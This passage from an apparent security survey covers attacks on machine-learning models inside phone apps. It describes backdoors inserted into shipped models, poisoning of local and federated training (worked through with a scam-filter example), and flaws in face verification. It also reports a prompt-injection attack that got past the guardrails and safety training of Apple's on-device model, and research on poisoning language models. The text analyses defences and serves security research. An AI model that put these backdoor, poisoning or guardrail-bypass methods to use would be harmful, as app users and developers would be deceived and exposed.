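Arakelyan and colleagues also report that their attack beat a strong black-box attack, but they allowed the black-box attack only ten queries per picture, so the comparison with white-box attacks is more informative. Someone attacking a phone app would have an even better starting point than the backbone, because the shipped model already performs the victim's task.

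Adversarial training doesn't remove this advantage, judging by *Lorica*. In its simulation, 15 participants train adapters together while each keeps its own final classifier. *Lorica* tests the resulting models against white-box PGD and against PAP, an attack that uses only the public pre-trained model.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | White-box attack (PGD) | Attack made on the public model (PAP) |
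| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.83% | 57.52% | 53.18% |
| STL-10, pictures in ten categories | 52.13% | 44.07% | 44.91% |
| Traffic signs | 81.54% | 73.92% | 74.80% |

An attacker who had never seen the personalised weights did about as well as one who had. This comparison is rough because PGD and PAP work differently, but it gives no sign that the personal classifiers stopped attacks from carrying over. None of the attacks compared was made on another participant's model.

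Several of the competing methods in *Lorica* classified attacked pictures more accurately than unaltered ones. Standard federated training with PGD, for example, scored 39.25% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 42.50% under attack. An attack that improves a model's accuracy isn't a demanding test, so *Lorica*'s reported advantage over these methods deserves some caution.

### Making copies differ on purpose

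A developer can also give each user a different version of the model before the user downloads the app, without relying on local training. Zhang and colleagues propose doing this with VeilNN, which inserts groups of artificial neurons whose outputs cancel out, makes small random changes to the weights, and splits or merges layers.

Their case for it begins with the preliminary test mentioned earlier, in which only retraining protected the network effectively. That network was a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds. In the main comparison, adversarial training had a defence success of 0%.

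The score of zero is weaker evidence against adversarial training than it seems. Identical models classify every picture the same way, so if the researchers counted only pictures that had already fooled the attacker's copy, any defence that left the copies identical would score zero. Adversarial training can still reduce how many pictures fool the attacker's copy. The shared model in Kim and colleagues' experiment classified 30% of attacked pictures correctly even though the attackers had its exact weights.

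VeilNN's defence success rate averaged 49.19% across five attacks, from 43.74% against PGD to 57.71% against a single-step attack. It fell as the attacks got larger, from 56.92% at the smallest ε to 35.29% at the largest, while the rate for retraining fell from 44.29% to 29.83%. The altered models' accuracy differed from the original's by 3.29% on average.

Blocking about half of the attacks would hinder a scammer who sends the same picture to a million phones, but the attack would still work on about half a million of them. Someone attacking a single person would have more trouble because they couldn't tell in advance whether their picture would work, although they could send several pictures.

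The protection also depends heavily on which model the attacker has:

| Where the attacker made the attack | Where they tried it | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One user's altered copy | Other users' copies | 45.51% |
| One user's altered copy | The original model | 41.61% |
| The original model | Users' altered copies | 80.03% |

VeilNN therefore needs the original model to stay on the developer's machines. Local training can't meet that condition, because everyone downloads the original. If locally trained copies differed from the original about as much as VeilNN's copies do, the 80% figure would be the more relevant one.

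The mathematical argument for VeilNN is also weaker than its test results. Part of the method changes a weight table's singular values, which measure how strongly the table amplifies inputs in certain directions, but doesn't change the directions. Zhang and colleagues argue that transfer can't exceed a constant times cos θ, where θ is the angle between the best attacks on two copies. But if no singular value changes by more than 10%, their formula gives a cosine of at least 0.98, which lowers the limit by at most 2%. The protection they measured must come from larger changes or from the method's other alterations. Small local updates may have the same problem, since they could leave the best attack's direction almost unchanged.

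### Attackers with several copies

An attacker who has copies from several phones can look for shared weaknesses. In the scam-filter example, the two phones' weights have opposite signs for the second input but the same sign for the first and third. A sender who knows both sets of weights can leave the second input alone and lower the other two by 0.11. The scam then scores −0.25 on the first phone and −0.03 on the second, so one picture fools both filters. It would probably also fool a third phone whose filter gave large positive weights to those two inputs.

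Kim and colleagues tested attacks by up to three cooperating attackers, whose data came from different parts of the overall mix. Each attacker altered the same picture, and the group averaged the alterations. Adding attackers made the attack more successful against ordinary personalised models but made little difference against pFedDef, which again suggests that robustness mattered more than variety. But three is a small group, and averaging finished alterations is a fairly simple method. Searching for a single change that fools all three models at once would probably work better.

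Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could compare VeilNN's copies statistically to recover the original weights. If the random changes were independent, averaging 25 copies would reduce them to about a fifth of their size. VeilNN rearranges the layers partly to make the copies hard to line up. The main results don't include a success rate for this attack, so the 45.51% applies only to an attacker with a single copy.

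Because the app trains locally, the sender can make several different copies of the model without using anyone else's phone. They can install the app a dozen times, correct each copy's decisions on a different selection of scams and harmless pictures, and look for an alteration that fools all twelve. These copies wouldn't match the victim's, but the sender could learn from them which weaknesses tend to survive personalisation.

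### When participants sabotage the training

Kim and colleagues also tested sabotage by having 10 of their 40 participants scramble the labels on their training pictures. This made both the shared and the personalised models less accurate when they had been trained in the ordinary way. Models with adversarial training resisted it better, which the researchers attribute to those models' greater exposure to abnormal examples.

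pFedDef could be vulnerable to participants who upload very large, harmful updates. Servers can often filter these out before averaging the updates, but the usual filters assume a single shared model and may not work when participants are training three models.

*Lorica* includes such a filter. Its server groups similar participants and discards updates unusually far from the middle of their group. In tests where 5–15% of participants were malicious, the filter preserved more accuracy and robustness than two standard filters added to an earlier version of the system. *Lorica* also reports that an honest participant with unusual data can look much like a malicious one. A server that removes every unusual update would therefore discard some of the variety that makes copies differ.

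Purely local training avoids this particular problem. Ten owners who taught their scam filters nonsense would spoil only their own ten filters.

### Training against the shipped model

A phone could also use its limited training time to resist the attack that a remote sender is most likely to make. *TransferBreaker* (2026) tries this for speech recognition, with an attacker who has the public base model but not the version that a developer has privately adapted from it. It generates attacks on the base model and trains the adapted model to withstand them, whereas standard adversarial training generates attacks on the adapted model as it changes. The adapted model then resisted attacks made on the base model substantially better than it did with standard adversarial training.

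For a phone app, the base would be the shipped model. Because its weights don't change, the phone could generate an attack on each new example once and reuse it in later training sessions, which would avoid much of the computation that adversarial training requires. A model trained this way would be less protected against a thief or malware that can read the personalised weights, because they would attack the current personalised model directly. A remote sender could also personalise a few copies of the shipped model and attack those instead.

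## Tampering with the model, its software and its training data

An attacker who can change an app can tamper with the model's stored weights, the software that prepares its inputs and uses its outputs, or the data and updates from which it learns, without having to find an input that fools the model. Any app that runs a model on the phone exposes the weights and software to whoever controls the phone. Training on the phone also exposes the learning process, which an attacker may be able to influence remotely.

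### Changing the stored model

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that leaves a model working normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Researchers used to plant backdoors by retraining a model, which finished phone models don't allow. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, got around this by attaching a second, very small network that looks for a trigger object, such as a printed warning sign. If m is 1 when the small network finds the trigger and 0 otherwise, the altered model outputs

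m · a + (1 − m) · b

where a is the answer the attacker wants and b is the original model's answer. The original weights stay as they were. On five standard models, accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points, and each answer took less than 2 milliseconds longer.

The researchers then searched 43,507 Android apps, found 116 that contained a suitable kind of model, and rebuilt each app with a backdoored version. They counted a rebuilt app as a success if it still ran normally, and 54 did. They demonstrated the trigger itself in three apps, which recognised traffic signs, faces and banknotes. Of the 62 apps that failed, 34 detected the modification and refused to run. The other 28 had file formats or inputs that the prototype didn't support, so a more complete tool might have succeeded on as many as 82 of the 116.

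The trigger is less reliable than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract gives a success rate of 93.5%, but this is the small network's overall accuracy, which includes correctly ignoring pictures without the trigger. The network detected the warning sign in 89.3% of the pictures that contained it, and a handwritten sign in only 58.1%. The face-recognition demonstration used a handwritten sign, but an attacker in front of a camera can usually try again if the network misses it.

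Later attacks are harder to spot. BARWM, the method in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, rebuilds a trainable version of the model and retrains it to react to an invisible message in a picture, without adding anything to the model's structure. The alteration differs for each picture. On models from real apps, BARWM's triggers worked 12.5% more often than DeepPayload's on average. The paper also reports that BARWM preserved 15.69% more of the normal accuracy on standard models, which is hard to reconcile with the small losses that Li and colleagues measured. Invisible triggers suit apps that receive pictures as files, such as the scam filter, while physical objects work better as triggers for apps that use a camera.

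TYPHON, which Huang and colleagues describe as the first practical attack of its kind, calculates harmful values for selected weights and writes them into the model file without retraining. The hard part is finding weights that change the intended answers without spoiling the others. THEMIS, the marking tool described earlier, also rewrites weights without training. It worked on most of the apps tested, which shows that many apps will run an altered model.

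*MalModel* (2024) hides ordinary malicious software in a model's weights. In one test, the researchers fitted 2.09 megabytes of it into a 4.73-megabyte model, which reduced the model's performance by 0.4%. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, flagged none of the resulting apps and none of Li's backdoored apps.

### Changing the software around the model

In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) altered the code that prepares pictures for the models, without changing the models themselves. They targeted apps that use ML Kit, Google's package of ready-made functions such as face detection. Changing the height, width or rotation that the app records for a picture can make the model fail, because it receives one that is sideways or the wrong shape.

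They could insert the code into 81.56% of 320 ML Kit apps. They show two apps in which face detection and selfie segmentation (separating a person from the background) stopped working as a result. They report that most of the apps they tested at random also malfunctioned, but don't give the number tested. As tested, the attack breaks the function but doesn't let the attacker choose the model's output.

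| Work | Apps tested | What counted as success | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | 116 with TensorFlow models | The app ran normally with a backdoored model | 54 (46.6%) |
| Sang and colleagues | 320 that use ML Kit | The researchers could insert code into the app | 261 (81.56%) |
| *THEMIS* | 403 that use machine learning | The tool embedded its mark in the app's model | 327 (81%) |

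These figures do not measure how many people an attacker could harm. The attacker still has to get the altered app onto somebody's phone, for example through an unofficial app store. Android refuses to install an altered app as an update to the genuine one, because the two carry different developers' signatures. Li and colleagues point out other ways to attack, such as replacing a model while the app downloads it or altering one the app keeps in shared storage.

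### The identity check

The person holding the phone has none of these delivery problems. A fraudster can install a modified version of the bank's app that reports a match whatever the model outputs. Adversarial training changes the model's output, which the modified app ignores, so even a model with 100% robust accuracy would not stop the fraud.

Moving the decision to a server stops a fraudster from replacing it, but the fraudster can still tamper with what the phone sends. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023) examined apps in which the phone takes the pictures and a server verifies them. Most were vulnerable to at least one of four types of attack, some of which needed only one photograph of the victim. The flaws were in the verification procedure, not in the model's resistance to adversarial examples.

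*Living a Lie* (2024) found a similar pattern in 18 software libraries that developers add to apps for face recognition. More than half had security flaws, mostly in the part that checks for a live person, and fraudsters could exploit them without a deepfake. The libraries appeared in 802 of the 18,096 apps scanned, and the flaws affected about 40% of those 802. Suppliers may since have fixed many of these flaws, but the studies suggest that a bank should secure the procedure before hardening the model.

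### Poisoning the scam filter through ordinary use

*Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) distinguishes poisoning attacks that ruin a model's accuracy, those that plant a backdoor, and targeted ones that change the answers for a few chosen inputs. Ruining accuracy takes many poisoned examples and is easy to notice, while a targeted attack needs few. Huang and colleagues also describe poisoning that makes a model on a phone run slower and use more power without reducing its accuracy, although the effect depends on the phone's hardware.

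A scammer would probably want a targeted attack, and the scam filter's owner could carry it out for them even if the owner labels every picture correctly. The scammer first sends harmless pictures that resemble a scam they plan to send later. The filter hides these pictures, the owner looks at them and marks them as harmless, and the filter learns to let similar pictures through.

A single correction can be enough, as the three-input filter shows. It has weights 2, −1 and 3 and a final number of −0.8, and it gives the planned scam (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) a score of 0.3. The scammer first sends a harmless picture with inputs (0.4, 0.1, 0.2), which the filter hides because it scores 0.5. The owner corrects the filter, which makes one update with the same step size of 0.5 as before. The weights become about 1.88, −1.03 and 2.94, and the final number becomes about −1.11. The unaltered scam now scores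 about −0.09, so the filter lets it through.

A real filter uses far more features and would normally take smaller steps, so the scammer would need more pictures. The owner would also have to correct the filter each time, unless the app treats opening or keeping a picture as a sign that it is harmless.

Planted examples have more influence on a phone because the training set is smaller. Ten of them make up 5% of a local set of 200 examples, but only 0.0001% of a server's ten million. However, an attack's success doesn't always depend on this percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes, even though the larger models trained on far more data. A large training set therefore doesn't protect against every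 kind of poisoning, although ten examples are far fewer than 250.

The main difference is that a poisoned server model reaches every user, while a poisoned local model affects only one phone. To poison a million phones, a scammer would have to send the harmless pictures to a million people. Scammers already send messages in bulk, so this may not deter them much, but the attack would work only on people who bother to correct their filters.

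A different version of this attack can be used against the identity check. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) studied face-recognition systems that update their stored record of a user's face as the user's appearance changes. An attacker who can submit samples during these updates can shift the record until it also matches their own face. With some classifiers, a single poisoned sample gave success rates above 40%. The attacker could be someone with occasional access to the victim's phone, and they would keep their access until the record changed again.

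### How federated learning spreads a poisoned update

In federated learning, an attacker with one phone can alter the model that all the phones share. Suppose 1,000 phones each send the server a change to the weights, and the server applies the average. An attacker who wants to change the shared model by d can send 1,000 × d, which contributes d after averaging. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues demonstrated this in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), where an attacker could plant a backdoor that worked immediately by taking part in a single round.

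An attacker can also poison the data and let the phone compute the update as usual. *SoK: Towards Security and Safety of Edge AI* (2024) points out that the server can't see this data. The attacker needs to poison the data on only some of the participating phones. The survey adds that a model recovers once the poisoning stops, so the attacker has to keep participating until late in training. Poisoning the updates directly takes fewer phones, and the model takes longer to recover.

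*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) notes that encrypting the stored examples doesn't prevent data poisoning by an attacker who controls the phone, because the attacker can read and change the examples while the phone is using them. The scam filter is more exposed, since anyone who can send the owner a picture can supply a training example, even without controlling the phone.

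The server can defend against oversized updates by shrinking every update to a length of at most c. One attacker among 1,000 phones can then move the shared model by no more than c/1,000 in a round. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) found that such limits, with a little random noise added, greatly weakened the backdoors it tested without much loss of accuracy. *Neurotoxin* (2022) made backdoors last longer by placing them in weights that honest participants rarely change much.

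Servers can also discard updates that look unusual, as the filter in *Lorica* does. This conflicts with secure aggregation, a common privacy measure that uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the phones' updates. Some designs do let each phone prove that its update is within the size limit.

### Does adversarial training help against poisoning?

Whether adversarial training protects against poisoned data depends on how the poison works. Some poisoned examples have correct labels and tiny, carefully chosen changes that teach the model a false pattern. Adversarial training should make these examples less effective, because it teaches the model not to rely on changes smaller than ε. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng et al., 2021) reported such an effect.

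The harmless pictures in the scam filter example don't depend on tiny changes, and adversarial training makes them more effective. Before learning from the picture (0.4, 0.1, 0.2), the app would alter it to look as much like a scam as ε allows. With ε = 0.1, the altered picture is (0.5, 0.0, 0.3), which scores 1.1, and the app would train the filter to call it harmless too. This single update lowers the planned scam's score from 0.3 to about −0.18, compared with −0.09 after ordinary training. Adversarial training extends each label to everything within ε of the example, so a misleading example affects how the filter treats more pictures. Genuine scams in the same training session would push the filter the other way, but a phone may have few of them.

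Backdoors may also become easier to plant. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) found that adversarially trained image models were more vulnerable to backdoors than ordinary ones. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, adversarially trained models held up better when participants scrambled their labels, but those labels were random errors, without the consistent pattern that lets a model learn a backdoor.

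Adversarial training on the phone also gives attackers more software to tamper with. An attacker who controls the app could set ε to zero, which would turn the defence off while the nightly training still appeared to run. Malware with write access to the adversarial images could replace them with its own before training.

### Signatures and attestation

The standard protection for a file is a digital signature. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the model and signs it with a private key, and the app checks the signature with the matching public key before it loads the model. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. Li and colleagues recommended such checks, together with encryption, against DeepPayload.

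A signature protects a user running the genuine app, for example if malware replaces the model file, but it doesn't stop whoever has the phone from removing the check from the app. Huang and colleagues raise this objection to MMGuard, whose integrity check runs in code that an attacker can study and rewrite.

A signature also does not show that the model was sound when the developer signed it. Huang and colleagues describe a backdoor that stays inactive in a model with full-precision weights and becomes active when the weights are rounded to 8-bit integers. A developer who started from such a public model could test it, find nothing wrong, compress it this way and then sign a model with an active backdoor.

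Attestation lets the developer's server do part of the checking. The server verifies a signed statement about the app or device from the phone's secure hardware or its operating system's supplier. Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity can both indicate whether a request comes from a genuine copy of an app, and Play Integrity also reports on the state of the device. The bank could refuse results from any app that fails. This would stop a simple modified app, but it wouldn't reliably detect somebody who takes control of the phone while the genuine app is running, and it can't verify what was in front of the camera.

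A bank can check a signature from the phone's secure hardware instead of relying on its app to report a yes or no. Apple lets apps create keys inside the Secure Enclave, a separate secure processor, which uses them only after authorising the request, for instance by recognising the owner's face. The bank sends a random number, the Secure Enclave signs it, and a modified app can't forge the signature. This works when a customer wants to send a large payment from a phone they registered earlier, but not when somebody opens an account. A fraudster can enrol their own face on their own phone, and the signature doesn't show whether that face matches the one on the identity document.

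### Limits on what the model can learn

Signatures and attestation don't stop poisoned examples, which reach a genuine app through its normal functions. The app could screen examples before training, but recent research casts doubt on how well that would work. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned training data for language models by building on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. The poison survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including paraphrasing every example with another model. They recommend examining the trained model as well as the data. Their attacker controlled much more than a sender of scam pictures does, so screening might still catch cruder poison on a phone.

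One way to examine the trained model is to reuse the 200 test pictures suggested earlier for checking robustness. They should reveal poisoning that damages the whole model, but a targeted attack is harder to detect. If two of the 200 pictures are forged notices from the courier that the scammer plans to imitate, a filter that no longer catches any such notices loses only one percentage point of accuracy, and an ordinary night's learning could change that many answers too. The test also misses a backdoor unless one of the pictures happens to contain its trigger.

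The app could also limit how far the weights may move from the shipped version. In the scam filter, count the final number as a fourth weight, whose input is always 1. If the four weights together can move a distance of at most r, the score of a picture x can change by at most

r · √(‖x‖² + 1)

where ‖x‖² is the sum of its squared inputs. For the planned scam, the square root is about 1.14. With r = 0.2, its score can fall by at most about 0.23, from 0.3 to 0.07, so the filter still catches it however many pictures the scammer plants.

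The same limit also blocks the owner's legitimate corrections. The harmless picture scored 0.5, and its score can fall by at most 0.22, to 0.28, so the filter will always hide it. The limit can't distinguish poisoning from personalisation because both change the weights in similar ways. A useful guarantee is also much harder to calculate for a deep network. The app must measure the distance from the shipped weights, since a limit on each night's change would let an attacker move the model a little further every night.

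If a check fails, the app can restore an earlier version. Keeping 30 nightly copies of a 1-megabyte adapter takes 30 megabytes. But someone has to notice the problem first, and a hidden backdoor might be older than every saved copy. The app can always return to the shipped model, although the owner would lose everything the filter had learned.

An attacker could also exploit the ability to go back to an earlier model. An old model with a known weakness still has a valid signature, so malware could restore it and undo the developer's repair. To prevent this, the app needs a record of the oldest version it may accept, in storage that the malware can't reset.

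### Weights that change every night

A signature works well for a shipped model because the developer knows exactly which weights are correct. After a night of local training, there is no such reference, because the developer has never seen the new weights and they should differ from phone to phone. As with MMGuard's fingerprints, anyone who controls the app could make it approve altered weights.

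A trusted execution environment could hold the signing key and sign only weights that approved training code had produced from a signed version. The signature would then show that nobody had rewritten the weights after training, but not that the training examples were trustworthy, so the poisoned scam filter would still receive a valid signature. The developer could check the training by repeating it on a server, but only if the phone sent over the examples, which would defeat the main purpose of keeping them on the phone.

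Face ID, Apple's face-recognition system, handles legitimate change another way. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, Apple trains the neural networks itself, while the stored mathematical representations of the owner's face change with use. The phone encrypts these representations for the Secure Enclave and never includes them in backups. After a successful match, Face ID may keep the new representation if its quality is good enough, but only for a limited number of further matches. After a failed match, it adds the new representation only if the match was fairly close and the user enters the passcode immediately afterwards. It discards this addition after a limited number of matches, or when the user stops matching it.

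These rules restrict who can cause a change, how large it can be and how long it lasts, without requiring anyone to know the correct final state. They depend on the passcode staying secret, so a relative who looks like the owner and knows the passcode might still be able to train the phone to accept their face.

*Biometric Backdoors* proposes comparing the angles between successive updates to the stored record, because a series of poisoned samples tends to move it in the same direction. With one sample, the method has an equal error rate of about 7%, meaning it can be set to miss about 7% of poisoned samples and reject about 7% of legitimate ones. After two poisoned samples in a row, it detects more than 99% of attacks. One sample was sometimes enough for an attacker to get in, so the check could come too late to protect the weakest classifiers.

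The scam filter could follow some of these rules by keeping its main network fixed and signed, learning only through a small adapter, accepting only explicit corrections and letting each one expire after a few months. A scammer would then have to keep sending harmless pictures for the filter to stay permissive, but the owner would also have to repeat some genuine corrections.

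## Machine learning services built into the operating system

An app developer can use a model that the phone's operating system already provides instead of shipping one and trying to protect it. Apple and Google both offer language models this way. The app sends text or a picture and gets an answer back, but never handles the weights.

Such an operating-system model service differs from a system runtime, which runs a model the app brings with it. Core ML is a system runtime, and so is Core AI, which arrived with version 27 of Apple's operating systems. According to Apple's *Core AI*, the new runtime handles neural networks, while Core ML remains the choice for other kinds of model, such as decision trees. With either one, the developer has to put the weights on the user's phone. Ziraph's *Apple rebuilt its on-device AI stack at WWDC 2026* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, notes that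 Core AI stores weights in a layout Apple hasn't documented, which may delay people who copy models but won't stop them for long.

Apple's model service is part of its Foundation Models framework. Google's is AICore, an Android system service that runs a small language model called Gemini Nano. Google's own phone and messaging apps use AICore to detect scams, jetstream.blog reports, so apps similar to the imaginary scam filter already work this way.

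According to Apple's *Foundation Models*, since June 2026 developers have been able to use the Foundation Models framework with Apple's model on the phone, a model they supply, or one on a server. Knowing that an app uses the framework is therefore no longer enough to tell whose model it uses.

### A request on an iPhone

Suppose a messaging app uses Apple's on-device model as its scam filter. The app first checks that the model is available, because the phone may be too old for it or may still be downloading it. The app then gives the model the developer's instructions and the text of the incoming message, and asks for one of two labels, "scam" or "not scam". From version 27, the app can also include a picture.

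The operating system stores the weights, and the app can reach the model only through the framework. According to Apple's *SystemLanguageModel*, controls called guardrails flag sensitive content in the model's input and output. Developers can relax the guardrails for some purposes, but the person who wrote Apple's safety guidance warns in a forum thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, that the model itself may still refuse to answer.

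The app can also give the model tools, which are functions the model can call while it works on an answer. The scam filter might have one that checks whether the user is expecting a parcel.

All of this happens on the phone unless the developer chooses a server model. One such model is a larger Apple model that runs on Private Cloud Compute, the company's servers for AI requests. *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (Hornberger and Li, 2026) demonstrates an app that analyses photographs on the device and then switches to the server model, which receives the conversation so far. It advises developers to consider privacy when making this switch.

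Developers might switch to the server model because it can take in 32,000 tokens at once, compared with 4,096 for the phone's model in version 26.4, and because it is free for those whose apps have had fewer than 2 million first-time downloads. They can also use another company's model. If they choose one from Anthropic, the app sends requests directly to Anthropic, and Apple doesn't see them. But in Apple's own features, the system itself decides when to use the servers, as heise's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* describes.

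### The same request on Android

On Android, the messaging app would send its request to AICore. Zhang and Couque (2024) explain in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* that AICore handles requests from one app at a time and isolates each request from the others. It checks the prompt against safety filters, runs the model, checks the answer and returns it to the app. It keeps no record of the prompt or the answer.

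AICore also follows the rules of Private Compute Core, a protected environment within Android. It can communicate with only a few other system packages, and according to Google's *Gemini Nano*, only a full operating system update can change the list of those packages. AICore has no direct internet access, so a separate program, whose source code Google publishes, downloads models for it.

These rules can protect a user's data from the app that benefits from it. In Zhang and Couque's example, a keyboard suggests replies to a conversation. Code inside the protected environment reads the conversation and passes it to Gemini Nano, so the keyboard can offer suggestions without access to the conversation. A messaging app would gain less from this, because it already has the messages.

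AICore's rules don't cover everything the app does. Since June 2026 Google has added a tool for building agents, which stores the conversation between requests and lets the model call the app's functions repeatedly. It has also added a hybrid option that can automatically send a request to Google's servers when a phone can't run Gemini Nano. A developer who uses this option might reasonably describe the scam filter as on-device, even though some users' messages would leave their phones.

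| | Apple's on-device model | Gemini Nano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the weights | The operating system | AICore |
| What isolates them | Apps can reach the model only through the framework | Apps can reach the model only through AICore, which also isolates requests from one another |
| What the filters check | Input and output; developers can relax them for some purposes | Input and output |
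| What an app can adapt | Instructions, prompts and tools | Instructions, prompts and tools |
| How updates arrive | With the operating system | Through Google's app store |
| When data goes to a server | When the developer selects a server model | When the developer uses the hybrid option and the phone can't handle the request |

Neither service would do much for the bank's identity check. A modified app can ignore the system model's answer too.

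### Are the weights harder to copy?

An app that uses one of these services doesn't contain the model, so the bulk scans of app stores described earlier would miss it. But the weights are still on the phone, as they were with SafetyCore and the smaller Apple models that Agyemang and colleagues could read. In 2024 Willison drew attention to a Reddit user who had found what appeared to be Apple's instructions for several AI features in a system folder on a Mac.

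Apple seems to protect its language model better than it protects those files. Researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind a large cybersecurity conference, examined the model for *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* and concluded that, as far as they could tell, users and apps can't read its weights directly.

However, Apple gave developers another way to obtain a version of the model. *Foundation Models adapter training* describes an adapter training toolkit that includes the main model's files for a particular system version. Training an adapter requires gradients that pass through the main model, so the toolkit had to provide those gradients. Any member of Apple's developer programme who accepted the terms could download the toolkit and run the model on their own computer.

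This gave developers nearly white-box access to a model on other people's phones. If the phones run a more compressed copy, "grey-box" is more accurate. The toolkit's last release is for version 26. Hornberger and Li say that Apple rebuilt the model from scratch for version 27, so the files become less useful to an attacker as people update.

Attackers can also query the current model on their own device. Apple provides a command-line program and a Python package that let anyone with a suitable Mac send it prompts from a script. Copying all of a language model's abilities would take an enormous number of queries. But a competitor who wanted only its judgements about scams could train a much smaller imitation on a few thousand messages, though the imitation might be less accurate.

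### Instructions hidden in a message

An attacker can attempt prompt injection without the model's weights. The model receives the developer's instructions and the incoming message as text, and it has no fully reliable way to treat the instructions as commands and the message as material to examine. A scammer could try to make the scam filter answer "not scam". If the model has tools, an attacker might try to make it use one.

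The risk depends on where the text in a prompt comes from. According to Apple's *Prompt*, prompts can contain text from outside sources, and developers should consider surrounding user input with their own wording to steer the model. This probably helps when an ordinary user goes off topic, but an attacker can write a message that takes the developer's wording into account.

Safety filters may not help much either. Apple's guardrails flag sensitive content, but a polite request to treat a parcel notice as genuine contains none.

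RSAC's researchers tested a stronger attack on Apple's on-device model. They got past both filters and the model's own safety training, and made the model produce an answer they chose. The attack succeeded on 76% of 100 random prompts, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

In RSAC's published example, the model insults the user. RSAC also warns of more serious consequences, such as access to health data in a fitness app or family videos in an editing app. A language model only produces text, so an attacker could reach that data only if the app gave the model a tool for accessing it or acted on the model's answer without checking it. Apple's framework supports such tools, so the warning is plausible, but the 76% figure measures control over the model's answer, not how often an attacker could reach someone's data.

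RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people were already using vulnerable apps. Its researchers counted the reviews of apps that Apple had highlighted for using the model and assumed that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write a review, which accounts for the tenfold range. The estimate excludes apps that Apple hadn't highlighted.

The researchers told Apple about the attack on 15 October 2025 and say Apple has since hardened the affected systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. They had seen no evidence that attackers had used the technique. Petros Efstathopoulos, who leads RSAC's research, told The Register (2026) that the change prevents the attack, but called prompt injection in general "a cat and mouse problem". Apple didn't respond to The Register's questions about the research or the fix.

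Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4* (2026) lists the vulnerabilities that Apple fixed in that release, and none of the entries concerns Apple Intelligence, the company's name for its AI features. Public evidence for the fix therefore comes mainly from RSAC. heise reports that Apple is said to have changed Private Cloud Compute as well.

It is also hard to tell which change stopped the attack. Apple replaced the on-device model in version 26.4, and an attack developed for one model may fail on its successor even if the filters haven't improved. Apple replaced the model again in version 27, so the 76%, which applies to software from 2025, shouldn't serve as an estimate for current phones.

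### One model for many phones

An attack on an app's own model normally threatens only that app's users, but an attack on a system model could work against every app that passes it text from strangers, on every phone with the same version. RSAC estimated that people owned at least 200 million devices capable of running Apple Intelligence in December 2025.

These targets vary somewhat. Apps give the model different instructions and tools, so an attack that works through one app may fail through another. Apple's model also comes in three versions, one for systems 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27. But an attacker can test an attack on all three with a few devices, and phones don't each have their own weights, as they would with local training.

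When apps share a system model, Apple or Google can also fix a weakness once for all of them. If 50 apps each contained their own scam-detection model with the same weakness, 50 developers would have to notice the problem, fix it and release an update.

Central repair can be slow. Apple released iOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026, 160 days after RSAC's report, and people then had to install it. Google may be able to move faster with Gemini Nano because it distributes AICore through its app store, so a new model doesn't have to wait for a new version of Android.

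Changes to a central filter can also disrupt working apps. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, version 26.4 improved the guardrails so that they would block harmless content less often. Around the release of version 26.5, a developer complained in *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* that the guardrails were rejecting a request that had worked a couple of weeks earlier. The reply recommended reporting the false alarm to Apple. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem was, but a developer who encounters it can't restore the old filter.

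False alarms could become a security problem for the scam filter. Some scams contain threats or sexual blackmail, which the guardrails might refuse to process. If the app lets a message through whenever the model returns an error, scammers could get past the filter by making their messages more offensive. If the app hides the message instead, the user may miss a genuine one. The developer in the forum thread was already using a more permissive setting, but noted that it doesn't apply when an app asks for an answer in a fixed structure. To use this setting, a scam filter might therefore have to request its label as ordinary text.

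Model updates cause similar difficulties. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to record the old model's answers and compare them with the new one's, because Apple includes the older model only in its beta programme. Developers who have tested their app's resistance to prompt injection should also repeat that test, since the old result applies to a model that updated phones no longer have.

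### Can an app train a model it doesn't hold?

Neither service lets an app change the main model's weights, so an app can't adversarially train that model. Until recently, the closest alternative was an adapter.

Apple's adapters use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where a layer would multiply its input by a table of weights W, LoRA keeps W fixed and uses

W + BA

where B and A are two much smaller tables that training can change. Suppose W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, which makes 4 million weights. If B has 2,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 2,000 columns, the adapter has 64,000 weights, or 1.6% as many. A large model has many layers, and an Apple adapter takes up about 160 megabytes in total.

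A developer could use an adapter for adversarial training by generating attacks on the combined model and training only the adapter's matrices, B and A. Apple suggests 100 to 1,000 examples to teach the model a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one.

This still wouldn't have been local adversarial training, because Apple's toolkit requires a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory or a Linux machine with a graphics processor. The developer would train the adapter there and, with Apple's permission, send it to users' phones. Everybody with the same system version would normally receive the same adapter, so their phones would differ from one another no more than before.

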